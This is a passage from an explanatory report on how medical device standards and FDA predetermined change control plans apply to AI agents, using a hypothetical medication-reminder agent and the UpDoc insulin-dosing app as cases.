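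Change control is the process for getting from one release to the next. Suppose the marketing team wants the agent to sound warmer. Someone writes a change request, the company analyzes its effects, and a named person approves or rejects it. If the request is approved, engineers edit the prompt, repeat the relevant development steps and tests, and release the new version. The company may also have to tell users and regulators. These steps are the same in all three safety classes. The law, not IEC 62304, determines whether a regulator must approve the change first.

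For an agent, the difficult step is analyzing the effects of a change. In conventional code, an engineer can usually trace which parts of a program depend on the part being changed, so a change that affects only the color of the reminder button doesn't require retesting the dosing rules. The parts of a prompt can't be isolated this way, because the model processes the whole prompt before every reply. An instruction to sound warmer might make the agent more likely to agree with a user who wants to take two tablets. The company should therefore assume that any edit to the prompt can affect any reply, and repeat all the tests that involve the model.

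Thorough testing after every edit is expensive, so the company has a reason to release edits in batches. Batching makes it harder to tell which edit caused a new problem. The expense also gives people a reason to treat a small rewording as too minor to count as a change, which would be a mistake.

An unannounced update to the supplier's model bypasses change control. The company can ask for a dated version and advance notice in its contract, run a fixed set of conversations every night to detect changes, and prepare a way to switch the agent off. It may not get those contract terms, because a small device maker has little leverage over a large model supplier, just as NEDA had little over Cass.

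### Problems that may not happen twice

Once the agent is on sale, the company must collect and investigate reports of problems, tell the people affected and look for trends. The standard's definition of an anomaly includes departures from the written requirements and from "someone's perceptions or experiences". This suits generated text well, because a clinician could report a reply like Woebot's remark about drinking even though it broke no listed rule.

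Suppose a user reports that the agent told her to take two tablets. An engineer sends the same message again and gets a good answer. If the failure occurs 1 percent of the time with that message, 20 attempts have an 82 percent chance of producing no failure (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The engineer might wrongly conclude that the user misread the reply.

To avoid this, the company needs a record of everything that went into the original reply, including the earlier conversation, the leaflet, the tool results, the settings and the versions of the prompt and model. Then the engineer can at least repeat the request. She can also use the log to confirm that the harmful reply happened, even if it never happens again. The logs contain health information, so the company has to protect them and limit who can read them.

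Someone also has to verify that the correction works. For a conventional fault, the engineer repeats the steps that used to cause it, and one success is often convincing. If an agent's fault is intermittent, she would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate had fallen below 1 percent. Those attempts would all use the same message, so she would also need to test other wordings.

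Looking for trends may be more productive than investigating each case alone. For example, someone might notice that five seemingly unrelated odd replies to five users all concern medicines taken once a week. The company can then test that group of medicines, or remove them from the agent's scope until it finds the cause.

### ISO 14971 and the guide that leaves out language models

IEC 62304 takes most of its risk management from ISO 14971, a standard that covers all medical devices. Under ISO 14971, a maker identifies the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. The maker then reduces the risks, checks that the measures work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, it collects information from real use and revises the analysis.

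IEC 62304 adds some steps for software, such as tracing which components could contribute to a hazardous situation. The standard explicitly includes indirect harm, for example when misleading information leads to the wrong treatment. The tablet agent can harm people only indirectly, since it never touches the patient.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The best is to remove the danger by design, for example by having the chatbot refuse all questions about methotrexate and refer the user to a pharmacist. Protective measures come second, such as a filter that blocks any reply advising two tablets. The weakest are warnings and instructions, such as the disclaimers that Cass partly relied on in Tessa's generated answers.

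None of this depends on how the software works, so the company can follow ISO 14971 for an agent as it would for a syringe, but it lacks detailed guidance. In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to using the standard for devices with machine learning. According to the abstract of ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the guide does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. A company whose model classifies photographs of skin can use it. The maker of the tablet agent has to manage its risks without the guide, and must work out for itself how to estimate the probability of a harmful sentence.

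### The draft second edition

The committee responsible for IEC 62304 has been trying to replace it for years. Kaestner says an earlier attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree, and the Johner Institute dates its withdrawal to late 2021 or early 2022. The current attempt produced a first committee draft in 2025, which drew nearly 1,500 comments. In *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, Kaestner and Furlong estimate that three experts spending five minutes on each comment would need 47 working days between them.

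In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee planned to issue a second committee draft within weeks. It did not expect the final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029. Some companies have given their customers earlier dates; Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, for example, announced that the new edition would arrive on August 12, 2026. In late October, IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) still described the new edition as a draft, so makers should keep using the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment.

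The draft would extend the standard from medical devices to all health software, including some wellness apps. It would also replace the three safety classes with two levels. Level I would cover software that is very unlikely to contribute to harm or could cause only negligible harm, and Level II would cover most software now in classes B and C.

The assumption about failure would also change. Makers would assume that their software contains defects, but they could assign a lower probability to those defects causing failures if they could justify it. A company whose generative agent had completed 3,000 clean test conversations might then argue for a lower level by claiming that harm is very unlikely, although the agent could still be failing 1 user in 1,000. As a safeguard in Kaestner and Furlong's slides, makers who cannot quantify the probability of defects causing failures should assume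 the highest level.

The draft explicitly covers health software that uses AI, according to *Medical device software*, the British standards body BSI's page inviting comments. But it excludes data quality and "validation of emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI software. The scope does not define "emergent", but the word most naturally means behavior that comes from training rather than from an engineer's specification. If so, the new edition would cover how the company versions its prompts and handles problem reports, but not how it shows that the model's advice about missed tablets is good.

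Kaestner told the webinar's audience that AI was deliberately kept a small part of the standard. His slides list an annex of guidance and new requirements for planning AI development. The committee may have reduced AI's part further since then. IntuitionLabs, citing a July account from the German engineering association VDE, reports that the latest working draft covers AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

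### Which standards cover validation

IEC 62304 is a process standard, which describes how to carry out the work, while separate product standards describe what the finished product must achieve. The standard in force excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software, and Team-NB explained in 2013 that this was intentional. It would therefore be unfair to call IEC 62304 a failure because it can't show that an agent gives good advice.

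IEC 82304-1 is the product standard for software sold on its own, such as the tablet agent. It mainly covers matters such as validation and labeling. Software inside a physical device, such as an infusion pump, comes under IEC 60601-1 instead. ISO 13485, the quality management standard to which Woebot Health was certified, also requires makers to validate their designs.

This division of labor is sensible and resolves the complaint against IEC 62304, but it doesn't give the company a method for validating the agent for its intended use. The company must still decide how many conversations to test, who should judge the replies and how many bad replies to allow. Makers of conventional software could settle much of this by testing each function with its intended users, but the tablet agent has one main function, which is to answer whatever people type.

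IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), also called IEC PAS 63621, covers the data that makers use to train, test or validate a device's AI model. The company has probably never seen the training data of a rented model, so it can't apply the document to that data, but it can apply it to its own test conversations, for example by checking that they represent the people who will use the agent and that qualified people labeled the replies. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional kind of publication that lapses after four years.

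IEC 63450, a standard for testing medical devices that use AI, is also being developed. The draft was open for comment in Germany until September 24, 2026 (DIN, *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

Until such standards are in force, a buyer can take a claim that the agent complies with IEC 62304 to mean only that the company should know which prompt is running, who approved it and how the company handled the last complaint. How reliable the claim is depends on who checked it. Team-NB points out that notified bodies only sample the evidence during an audit, so passing one doesn't prove full compliance. A testing laboratory can examine the processes and documents more closely and issue a certificate, but the certificate would still not cover whether patients should follow the agent's advice.

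## Predetermined change control plans: from locked to adaptive models

Under IEC 62304, the company behind the tablet agent must assess, test and record every change to its product. US law determines whether it must also wait for the FDA's permission. If the agent had 510(k) clearance, the company would decide this itself for each change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker settle some of these questions with the FDA in advance.

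### When a software change needs a new 510(k)

A maker needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major difference to the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks the rule for software into questions:

| Question about the change | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Record it |
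| Does it only return the software to the specification the FDA last cleared? | Record it |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? | Probably a new 510(k) |
| Does it involve a new or altered safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm? | Probably a new 510(k) |
| Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? | Probably a new 510(k) |

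If none of these applies, the maker writes down its reasoning, keeps it on file and releases the change. An FDA investigator can ask to see the file later. In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its quality system rule with ISO 13485, but this changes little about the process. A note in the companion guide, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), describes the two sets of requirements as substantially similar.

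Under the rule, improvements count as significant effects, so a change intended to make software much better at finding disease probably needs a new clearance. Good test results don't remove that requirement, because the rule concerns what a change could do. The maker also has to compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, so it can't avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

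Even a prompt edit that tells the tablet agent to sound warmer could affect its dosing advice. A strict reading of the rule would therefore require a new 510(k) for that edit, unless safeguards in the cleared version already control the risk.

### Why adaptive models needed another route

The ordinary rule suits a locked model, which stays the same until an engineer changes it. The maker can compare the old and new versions and hold the new one back while the FDA reviews it. If a model instead retrained itself every night on data from that day's patients, and each retraining could significantly affect its performance, the maker would need 365 clearances a year. The model would also change many times during each review.

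The FDA took up this problem in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The agency conceded that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive" AI. It proposed that a maker describe in its original submission how the model might change and the steps for making those changes. The FDA would review both once. The maker could then release any change within the agreed limits, as long as it followed the agreed steps and kept records.

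The FDA's proposal for software that changes by learning placed AI software on a spectrum from locked software, such as decision trees, to software that learns continuously. Generative chatbots raise another problem because their replies can vary even when they aren't learning. A chatbot with fixed parameters and random sampling therefore doesn't fit anywhere on that spectrum.

### From sequencing tests to section 515C

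The FDA had already reviewed plans for future changes to several genetic sequencing tests, but it said in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to apply the idea fully. Congress granted those powers in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. If a change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved, the maker doesn't need to file a new 510(k) or, for a high-risk device, a supplement. FDA staff said in a webinar that section 515C covers all types of device, not just software or AI.

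The statute also bars planned changes that take the device outside its intended use, and it requires a 510(k) device to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A competitor that later uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version from before the planned changes.

The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) finds that the final version stayed close to the draft, and that the most noteworthy change was a title covering AI in general instead of machine learning alone. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. Its summary of the reissued version (FDA, 2025) describes the same three parts, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists much the same contents.

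The FDA's final 2024 guidance is narrower than its 2019 proposal, which suggested that a plan might let software move from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definitive diagnosis. In the final guidance, the FDA expects nearly all planned changes to stay within the uses and patients it has already authorized.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends limiting the number of changes and making each one specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether all customers will get the same version. The plan can include a version for one hospital if it explains which local conditions justify it.

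The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance testing and release. The maker sets the passing scores in advance and keeps the test data away from its developers. The maker also compares each new version with the original device as well as the latest one, so that small losses don't accumulate unnoticed. If a version fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

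The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, retraining a model to catch more disease might add a few false alarms, and supporting a cheaper camera might add a few more. Doctors might tolerate either increase alone but start ignoring the alarms if both happened.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that nobody may sell, and the FDA can seize it. Manufacturers therefore take a legal risk when they write an overambitious plan.

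The FDA illustrates the limits of these plans with six hypothetical devices. One flags chest X-rays that show a misplaced feeding tube, and its plan covers better detection and additional X-ray machines. The maker needs a new submission if it also trains the model to detect collapsed lungs, even if the model is just as accurate at the new task. Another analyzes photographs of skin, and its plan covers more smartphones but not a thermal camera or a version for patients. None of the six holds a conversation or generates text.

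The guidance also covers continuous learning, in which software changes the model without a person's involvement. The FDA says it will consider plans that include automatic updates, but that these updates add complexity. It suggests that makers set boundaries on how far the model may change and talk to the agency before applying. This leaves makers with little idea what evidence would be enough.

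### Retraining an image classifier

The feeding tube software shows how precise a plan can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 94 percent of misplaced tubes on X-ray machines from two manufacturers, and the company wants to support a third. It could write the planned change like this:

*We will retrain the model on chest X-rays from the third manufacturer's machines. We will test it on 400 new X-rays from those machines, all showing misplaced tubes. We will release it only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 90 percent.*

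To pass, the model must flag at least 372 of the 400 X-rays, or 93 percent. A version that truly finds 94 percent of misplaced tubes would pass about 83 percent of the time, while one that finds only 90 percent would pass about 2 percent of the time. The company could reduce the risk of rejecting a good version by collecting more X-rays. It would set similar limits for false alarms and for the two older types of machine.

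The company must not keep testing new versions until one passes by chance. If it built ten versions that each found only 90 percent of misplaced tubes, the chance of at least one passing would be roughly one in five, assuming independent results. Developers could also tune the model to the test images. The FDA therefore asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used a plan in much this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data were not used in training. The maker also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Such plans were developed for models that keep learning, but the maker used one to update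 a locked model.

### Writing the same plan for an agent

Suppose the tablet agent's company wants a plan for three changes. It would like to reword the prompt, add a tool that looks up when patients last collected their medicine, and move to the supplier's next foundation model. It can specify a good deal:

| | New X-ray machines | New prompt | New tool | New foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
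| What changes | Parameters, after retraining on specified images | Sentences about tone | Access to collection dates | One dated version replaces another |
| Limits | Same type of image, minimum resolution | Safety instructions stay word for word | Read-only, no other records | Same supplier, same prompt and tools |
| Test | 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes, plus tests for false alarms | Thousands of conversations for each safety requirement | The same, plus checks that the dates are correct | The same as for the prompt |
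| What the company can't specify | How the model handles tube positions missing from the test | How the new tone affects advice on every other subject | What the agent will infer from the dates | What the supplier changed, and what else the new model does differently |

The company can also set a numerical threshold. Suppose it has 20 safety requirements, such as never advising a double dose, and wants to show that the agent violates each one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 relevant conversations. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 conversations without a violation for each requirement, or 60,000 in all. But even an agent that violates each requirement in only 1 in 10,000 conversations would have about a 0.25 percent chance of getting through all 60,000 without a violation.

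A fairer test would be larger, with about 9,200 conversations for each requirement, so the company could allow up to four failures and still show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The same good agent would then pass all 20 tests about 95 percent of the time. Every change would require 184,000 conversations. Software can simulate that many patients, but pharmacists couldn't grade all the replies, so the company would probably use another language model as the grader.

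The grader then becomes part of the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to change how it decides which answers are correct. The company needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. By the same reasoning, an update to the grading model could put the tablet agent's company outside its plan.

The larger difficulty is that no list of requirements covers everything the agent might write. The X-ray software either flags an image or doesn't, so its only possible mistakes are missed tubes and false alarms.

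A new tool widens the gap because it lets the agent do new things. If the agent can see when patients collect their medicine, it might notice that a patient is late for a refill and tell her she has been skipping tablets. The product would then be monitoring whether patients take their medicine, which resembles adding detection of collapsed lungs to the feeding tube software. A tool that ordered medicine would change the product even more.

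The foundation model is the hardest part to fit into a plan. The FDA wants to know what data the maker will use for retraining, which parts of the model will change and why. The tablet agent's company can't answer, because its supplier trains the model. Under the ordinary rule, completely rewriting a device's core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the maker claims the same performance. Replacing the foundation model looks like at least as large a change.

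The FDA also asks whether a plan includes criteria for returning to the previous version, but the company can go back only while the supplier keeps the old model available. An unannounced update by the supplier could also put the company in breach of its plan, because the FDA treats failure to follow a plan as a deviation even when the company is unable to follow it.

### Changes and variation

A PCCP covers changes to the product, not variation in an unchanged product's output. If two patients send the same message and the software samples different replies, the maker has no change to test or record. The FDA has to judge the safety of that variation when it first reviews the device, and a good PCCP can't make up for weak evidence at that stage.

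For an agent with memory, what counts as a change to the product depends on what the FDA authorized. If the authorized product saves notes about each patient, a reply that differs next week because of those notes is ordinary variation, but the company modifies the product if it changes which kinds of notes the agent saves. An agent that could rewrite its own standing instructions would modify the product automatically, so its change control plan would need firm limits on what the agent could rewrite.

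It can also be hard to tell from the outside which of the two has happened. Suppose the tablet agent breaks a safety requirement in 1 of 1,000 conversations and has 2,000 conversations a day. The company should expect an average of two failures a day. Eight in one day would be strong evidence of a change, because an unchanged agent would produce eight or more on only about one day in 900. The company should still investigate the expected failures, since a patient may have followed the advice.

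### How many plans the FDA has authorized

Few makers use PCCPs. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues found that 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the first of these dates from the third quarter of 2023. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that an earlier count by Brendan O'Leary, a former FDA official, found roughly three dozen.

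Dabek's team looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four in 72 percent of cases. The researchers used the FDA's public databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in documents the public can't see. Among the plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70 percent relied on labeling or instructions, and only 30 percent included contacting users directly. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might miss an update.

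Eglovitch does not break down the types of change or mention a plan for a generative function. UpDoc, the conversational agent with a fixed dose calculator, has a PCCP, but a plan for a product that uses a language model need not cover the text the model generates.

Dabek and his colleagues call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers have not been identified. One likely reason is that a maker has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before the product goes on sale. A maker that expects only minor changes also has little to gain from a plan, because it can already record those changes without asking the FDA.

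### Should agents have such plans?

Supporters of these plans emphasize speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay improvements to systems that learn from clinical use. The argument may be stronger for agents, because suppliers retire the models that agents run on. A company waiting for a new 510(k) might have to withdraw its agent when its model is retired, or leave a known fault unfixed.

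The law allows for such plans. Section 515C is not limited to any particular technology, and the FDA says more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. European law has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises further ideas for controlling changes to generative devices.

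Critics can reply that the tests aren't ready. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional testing assumes repeatable results, separable parts, explicit requirements, stable conditions and behavior that stays correct after release. Agents strain all five assumptions. Of the 262 papers reviewed, 105 mainly concerned agents' behavior, but only 14 concerned whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time, which a PCCP depends on. The review counted papers without judging their quality, so it shows which topics researchers have studied but not how good their methods are.

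*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, another review, cautions that a PCCP is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement. It may also be too early to ask whether a PCCP could cover medical agents that improve themselves. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as an aspiration rather than a solved problem, at least in medical imaging.

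The critics have the stronger argument when a plan would let a company replace the model in an agent that writes its own medical advice. Speed matters, but that is as much a reason to make reviews faster as to skip them. A plan is much easier to defend if the model only identifies the medicine and the time of the missed dose, and the advice comes from a tested rule and prewritten text. The company could then score a new model much as it scores the X-ray software, by counting how often the model gets the medicine and the time right.

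## UpDoc: a conversational agent around a fixed dose calculator

The design of UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, comes close to this. Patients report their blood glucose by voice or text, and a fixed calculation that their own clinician set up determines the next insulin dose. The FDA cleared the app on December 23, 2025, together with a PCCP. The app's maker, also called UpDoc, says it uses large language models, but neither of the FDA's two main documents on the clearance mentions one.

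Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people who start taking it usually need several dose changes, a process called titration, before their glucose reaches the target range. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can cause hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can make a person pass out. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) report in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that clinicians typically adjust the dose at visits three to six months apart, and that most patients on insulin don't get the best dose for them.

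### From a spoken reading to a dose

The company's summary of the device, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes three pieces of software. Clinicians use a web portal to set up each patient's treatment plan. Patients use a phone app to report their glucose, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took. A cloud application connects the two and consists of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service.

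Neither FDA document explains exactly how the two services divide the work. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from the FDA's documents and the company's patents that the conversational service turns speech into structured data, and the clinical service then applies the dosing protocol. The following example assumes this inference is right and uses invented numbers.

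A doctor prescribes 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening and sets a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL for glucose before breakfast. Her protocol adds 2 units if the average of the last three morning readings is above 130. The patient's last two readings were 158 and 171.

1. The patient says, "I was one sixty-two this morning, and I took my insulin last night."
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
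3. The Conversation Service picks out the facts (morning glucose 162, last night's dose taken) and asks about anything missing, such as symptoms.
4. The Clinical Service averages 158, 171 and 162, which gives about 164.
5. Because 164 is above 130, the protocol adds 2 units. The Clinical Service checks that the new dose of 22 units is within the patient's limits.
6. The app tells the patient to take 22 units this evening, and the doctor can see the change in the portal.

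Steps 4 and 5 are arithmetic, which a tester can check the same way as the missed-tablet rule. A language model, if the product has one, would run in step 3 and perhaps in steps 2 and 6.

### Limits on the dose

The clinician decides the treatment in advance, choosing one of 14 insulins, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The software can't change the dose by more than 20 percent at a time unless she sets a different limit.

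That limit applies to each increase, not to the total. Depending on the insulin, a clinician can allow an increase as often as every three days. Nine increases of 20 percent in four weeks would take a patient from 20 units to 103 (20 × 1.2⁹), so the maximum dose is an important second limit. The invented protocol above would reach only 38 units in the same time.

The software can lower a dose daily, because low glucose is more urgent than high glucose. If it keeps lowering the dose, it flags the case for the clinician to review. It can also tell a patient with a low reading to eat something sweet, or direct someone to contact their clinician or get medical help immediately.

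The rule for symptoms is stricter. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or locking the system. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the software always locks the system and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The lock also stops the dose from rising, so it does more than the apologies in Tessa's original script.

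Because of the lock, the software only has to detect that the patient has mentioned a new symptom, not interpret it. Detection is easier, but still not trivial in free conversation.

### Cleared without a clinical trial

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the device 85 days later. The predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's dose calculator. Patients type their glucose readings into d-Nav or transfer them from a meter, and the software calculates their next insulin dose within limits much like UpDoc's.

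The company tested the software under IEC 62304, tested its cybersecurity, and ran human factors studies, which check whether people can use a device safely. It did no clinical testing, so the FDA had no trial results on whether UpDoc's users reached their target glucose or avoided hypoglycemia.

This seems reasonable for the arithmetic. The clinician's protocol determines the dose, clinicians have long used such protocols, and ordinary software tests can show that the program follows the protocol. The case is weaker for the conversation, the main feature d-Nav lacks.

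The evidence about the conversation probably came from the human factors studies. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* states that the patients in these studies had varying experience with technology and with managing diabetes, and that users could operate the device without errors that might endanger patients. But it doesn't state how many people took part or how often the software recorded spoken values correctly. If, for example, 30 patients had each made ten spoken entries without a mistake, the rule of three would still allow an error rate as high as 1 percent.

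The two documents also differ on what was new. The company's summary lists voice and chat entry, symptom reports and built-in safety advice as differences from d-Nav. The FDA's comparison table shows only one difference, the list of insulins. The FDA may have examined the conversation closely in material it didn't publish, but another company could not tell from these documents how much testing was enough.

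The legal category gives little guidance either. The FDA classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation whose title refers to calculators for predicting lung function. Innolitics points out that this regulation has no detailed list of requirements, unlike many created through the De Novo route. A De Novo decision might have set public requirements for spoken entry that later products would have to meet. Without one, a competitor could name UpDoc as its predicate and have no such list to follow.

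### Does the cleared device contain a language model?

On June 25, 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". It also announced $18 million in funding and first deployments at several health systems, including Cleveland Clinic and UCSF Health.

MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told the outlet that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of them enabled by generative AI. The article also quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, on the need for FDA leadership, but does not mention his company's claim.

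Both statements could be true. The FDA may not count a device as generative if its language model only collects data and a fixed program makes the decision. The company may have added the model after the clearance, or may regard it as a separate function that the FDA doesn't regulate. Alternatively, the spokesperson may have overlooked UpDoc, or the company may have overstated what the FDA had cleared.

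When the announcement came out, Innolitics thought it might refer to a second, newer clearance that the FDA had not yet listed. A newer clearance would not resolve the conflict, because the spokesperson's statement, made almost three months after the announcement, would contradict it too. Two law firm publications, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, connect the announcement to the December clearance and attribute the word "first" to the company.

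News reports from 2024, which Innolitics cites, said that the company's technology used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The reports make the company's claim plausible but don't show which model, if any, was in the version that the FDA reviewed. The panel on mental health chatbots wanted labels to name the foundation model, but the FDA's public documents on this device give no model name, version, prompt or temperature setting.

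UpDoc is a weaker precedent than some commentary suggests. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) repeats a law firm's description of the clearance as a possible "regulatory blueprint" for clinical AI. The documents support only the narrower conclusion that the FDA didn't ask for a clinical trial before letting patients speak or type their data into a dose calculator. They don't show how the agency would test a language model, or that it tested this one.

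The announcement also describes a broader product than the one the FDA cleared. In the company's example, the platform detects that a patient's glucose is drifting, adjusts the insulin, arranges a follow-up test and records everything in the patient's health record. The clearance covers only insulin instructions and related safety advice. The other functions may be administrative and need no clearance, but a hospital should ask which parts the FDA reviewed.

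### The Stanford trial tested an earlier system

According to the announcement, the platform follows a "landmark clinical trial" at Stanford, which Nayak and colleagues ran from 2021 to 2022. They gave 16 people with type 2 diabetes an Amazon smart speaker with software for adjusting insulin. Another 16 got usual care from their clinicians, plus a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log. In a daily conversation of about two minutes, for eight weeks, people in the first group reported their glucose and insulin to the speaker, and it told them what dose to take.

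| | Voice system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the glucose target by eight weeks | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Episodes of mild hypoglycemia | 11 | 10 |

These differences are large, but the trial was small and relied mostly on patient-reported data. Glucose got worse in the usual-care group, which may have made the system look better than it would against a more typical comparison group. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia, but with only 16 users, that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 17 percent over eight weeks.

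The Stanford system shared UpDoc's central idea of calculating doses with a protocol chosen by the patient's clinician. But it ran on Amazon's Alexa platform, and the researchers describe it as rules-based and deterministic. They mention large language models only as a recent advance that might make such systems more engaging. The system adjusted only once-daily insulin, while UpDoc can also handle mealtime and premixed insulin.

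Vakili, one of the researchers, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the trial used a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time" but delivered the same model of care. Digital Health Insights blurs this distinction by writing that the trial found "the technology" effective, although it also notes that the company was founded three months after the trial ended.

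The trial is good evidence for adjusting doses frequently at home. Nayak and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the frequent adjustments and to patients following the protocol, and Vakili said much the same in his interview. The trial doesn't show that a conversation works better than buttons, because no group used an ordinary app with the same dosing rules. It also doesn't show how often a language model would record the wrong number.

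### A change plan written for a calculator

The PCCP that the FDA cleared with UpDoc allows five kinds of change, according to the company's summary. The FDA's decision summary announces six categories and then lists five. The sixth could be a slip, or a category that dropped out of the published text. The examples below come from the decision summary:

| Kind of change | Example | What a mistake could affect |
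|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | How many glucose readings the software averages | Doses for every patient on the default setting |
| Insulin products | Adding a newly approved insulin | Dosing ranges for that insulin |
| Dosing features | Counting carbohydrates to set a mealtime dose | A calculation that patients haven't used before |
| Interface | Adding Spanish or Mandarin | The wording of instructions |
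| Ways to enter data | Importing readings from another glucose monitor | Units, dates and times |

Every change must pass all its software tests. Data from a new source must exactly match what a person would have entered by hand, and every unit conversion must be correct. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, and no change may alter the core clinical decisions. Clinicians and technical staff also review each change, and the company tells users about it in the app and the portal.

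A 100 percent pass rate makes sense for a calculator. If the software works out 22 units in 9,999 tests and 23 in one, an engineer should find the fault before release. The requirement makes less sense for speech and language. Software that recorded 99.9 percent of spoken values correctly would have only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 test entries without an error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so a company that had to pass every test would have a reason to run fewer of them.

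Deterministic logic can also repeat the same dosing error for every patient. If the company changed the default number of glucose readings the software averages from three to seven, the software would still be predictable, but it would take longer to respond when a patient's glucose rises. Clinical reviewers would have to catch this, since the software tests would show only that the program averages seven readings correctly.

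The company's summary allows new dosing features "within the cleared dosing logic", while the FDA's version includes carbohydrate counting and sliding scales (doses based on the current glucose reading). These look like new calculations. The FDA may have accepted them in advance because d-Nav already offers carbohydrate counting, so the agency knew how such a feature works.

Neither version of the plan mentions replacing a language model. If the device contains one, replacing it doesn't fit any of the five categories, and the company would have to decide under the ordinary rule whether it needs another 510(k). The company could argue that the dose calculation hasn't changed, but if the new model missed more symptoms, the lock would protect fewer patients, which could significantly affect safety.

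Adding a language raises a similar question. Translating the buttons and instructions into Mandarin changes the interface, and a qualified translator can check every line. Letting patients speak Mandarin to the agent is a larger change, because the software must recognize numbers and symptoms in that language. The FDA's examples mention only the instructions and the app's interface, so the company shouldn't assume that the plan covers Mandarin conversation.

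### What can still go wrong

If the dose calculation is fixed, the main danger is that it receives the wrong facts. Innolitics also argues this, and considers wrong facts a more serious risk than a model inventing an insulin dose.

"One fifteen" and "one fifty" sound alike. Suppose the patient in the earlier example later has readings of 126 and 128, then reports 115, and the software records 150. The true average is 123, which calls for no change, but the recorded average is about 135, so the protocol adds 2 units. This is a small mistake, and later readings would probably reveal it. Averaging also reduces the error, from 35 in the one reading to about 12 in the average.

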